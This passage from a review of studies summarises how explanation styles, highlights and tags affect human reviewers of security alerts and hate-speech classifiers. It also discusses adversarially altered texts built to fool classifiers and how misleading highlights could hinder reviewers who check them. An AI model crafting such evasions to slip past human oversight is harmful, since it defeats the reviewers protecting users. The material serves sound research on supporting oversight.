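*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining a security alert. Rajhans is a senior manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false alarms.

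The first style showed only the AI's confidence, with bars and shading. The second explained the AI's recommendation in two or three sentences. The third was counterfactual and described what would have changed the recommendation. For example, the alert would have had lower priority if the sender's address hadn't been on a list of known threats. The fourth showed confidence first and let participants open a written explanation.

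| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence and written reasons | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The differences in accuracy are large, but each percentage comes from only 96 decisions, and half of the participants weren't working analysts. Rajhans advises caution because of the small sample. The study also had no condition without an explanation, and none of its explanation styles used word highlights. The trust figures are hard to interpret. Rajhans calls them "trust calibration", which should mean trusting the AI when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong, but they come from a questionnaire about how much people trusted it.

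The counterfactual style is the most interesting for altered texts because it can mention a word that isn't in the text, such as the missing "excellent". Rajhans's participants worked with alerts that hadn't been altered to fool the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether counterfactual explanations would help them notice tampering. It does suggest a drawback, since these explanations took the longest and produced the highest workload.

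Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Wording can matter even when the underlying system stays the same. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* describes a simulated alert-sorting task in which the phrasing of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts affected whether people relied too much on the AI or remained sceptical. This task also used security alerts rather than texts.

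### Content moderators

The best evidence that highlighting can help professionals comes from content moderation. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with a general description of the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with tagged phrases. In a post that compares immigrants to parasites, for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

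Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post. Tagged phrases reduced this by 1.34 seconds (7.4%), or about 22 minutes over 1,000 posts. The general descriptions had no measurable effect on speed. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, which Calabrese and colleagues measured against existing labels from crowd workers.

The benefit varied between moderators. With the tags, nine of the 25 became significantly faster, 13 showed no clear change and three became slower. All three who became slower had started the experiment with the tagged posts, so they may still have been getting used to the material. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tags to the other displays, though only 36% had become significantly faster. The tags may have made the work more pleasant, but the preference for them is a poor estimate of the time they saved.

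In a tenth of the cases, the post broke no rule but the explanation claimed that it did. In another tenth, the post broke a rule but the explanation was wrong. The moderators' accuracy didn't change significantly in either group, even though they made 2,000 decisions of each kind with tags. Experienced people who know the rules may be harder to mislead than crowd workers.

However, the experiment had no attacker, and every explanation supported labeling a post harmful, so moderators never saw one that wrongly suggested an abusive post was harmless. The experiment also used tags instead of word scores. A tag shows a moderator what a phrase means and which rule it breaks, rather than only that the phrase influenced the classifier, as a word score does. Human annotators supplied the tags because the best available program for producing them had an F1 score of only 53%.

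*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic tags with 100 people recruited through a crowd-work platform. Each participant judged whether about 63 posts were hate speech. One display highlighted phrases that showed hostile intent, such as a threat, and another highlighted mentions of social groups. Each display had a random version for comparison.

| What people saw | Correct decisions | Seconds per post |
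|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 67% | 27.0 |
| Intent highlights | 79% | 33.3 |
| Random intent highlights | 66% | 38.3 |
| Group highlights | 68% | 34.1 |
| Random group highlights | 64% | 39.5 |
| Classifier's confidence | 71% | 31.8 |
| Random confidence | 67% | 33.7 |

Intent highlights raised accuracy by 12 points, a far better result than in most experiments with word scores. Part of the gain may come from how the posts were chosen, because five senior moderators selected them from data that already contained the tags. People took about six seconds longer with intent highlights, but the professionals at Snapchat became faster with tags. Perhaps they already knew the rules and used the tags to find the relevant phrase.

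The random highlights give a rough idea of how false highlights might affect reviewers. They slowed people down by 11 to 12 seconds per post, more than 40%, but lowered accuracy by only one to three points. If reviewers of altered texts react the same way, the many false highlights in the benchmarks would waste a lot of their time, even if they seldom led to a wrong decision. However, false highlights on altered texts may be harder to dismiss than random ones.

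As at Snapchat, no attacker had written the posts to fool a classifier. The highlights came from a separate model that Carvallo and colleagues had trained to recognise intent, so they added information about the post instead of explaining the classifier's decision. This approach might work better than word scores for disguised abuse. If a classifier labels an altered threat "harmless", its own word scores can only explain that mistake, but a second model might still mark the threat. The second model would also have to withstand the attack, and nobody seems to have tested this with reviewers on altered text.

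Written explanations can also help when no single word reveals the abuse. *BiasX* (2023) reports an experiment in which more than 450 crowd workers saw explanations of the prejudice that a text post implied. The explanations helped them recognise subtly toxic posts. The experiment again involved no attacker, and the explanations were about what the posts meant.

### Answering for a decision

Professionals often have to justify their decisions to other people, which laboratory experiments usually leave out. Singh and Mulgund (2025) interviewed 12 people, including threat analysts and heads of security, for *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* ("infobesity" means information overload). They found that AI tools moved some of the effort from reading alerts to checking confidence scores, attribution highlights and records of where the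 evidence came from. They call this extra work "explanation load".

Roch and colleagues found no such increase in their participants' reported workload. The setting may explain the difference. A participant in an experiment has to understand one system for a short time, whereas an analyst may have to check explanations from several tools all day and record the results. Interviews can reveal this work, but they don't measure how much time it takes or whether the explanations save as much time elsewhere.

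Singh's research has since grown to 32 interviews. *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, a University at Buffalo summary written by AI and edited by staff, reports that organisations use second opinions, double approvals and written records when people want to override an AI recommendation. Analysts consider both whether a decision is correct and whether they could defend it to auditors, lawyers or regulators. Their trust in the AI rises after visible successes and falls after errors.

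These interviews covered security alerts in general, but the rules for overriding a system matter a great deal for altered texts, where overriding the classifier is always right. If reviewers can accept its label with one click but need a second opinion and a written explanation to reject it, they have a reason to accept it when they are busy, regardless of what the highlights show.

Highlighting an absurd word such as "fries" could make an override easier to defend, because the reviewer could cite that word in the written explanation. If the highlights fall on "slow" instead, the reviewer has to argue against a plausible reason for the label and has no highlighted word to cite as evidence of tampering.
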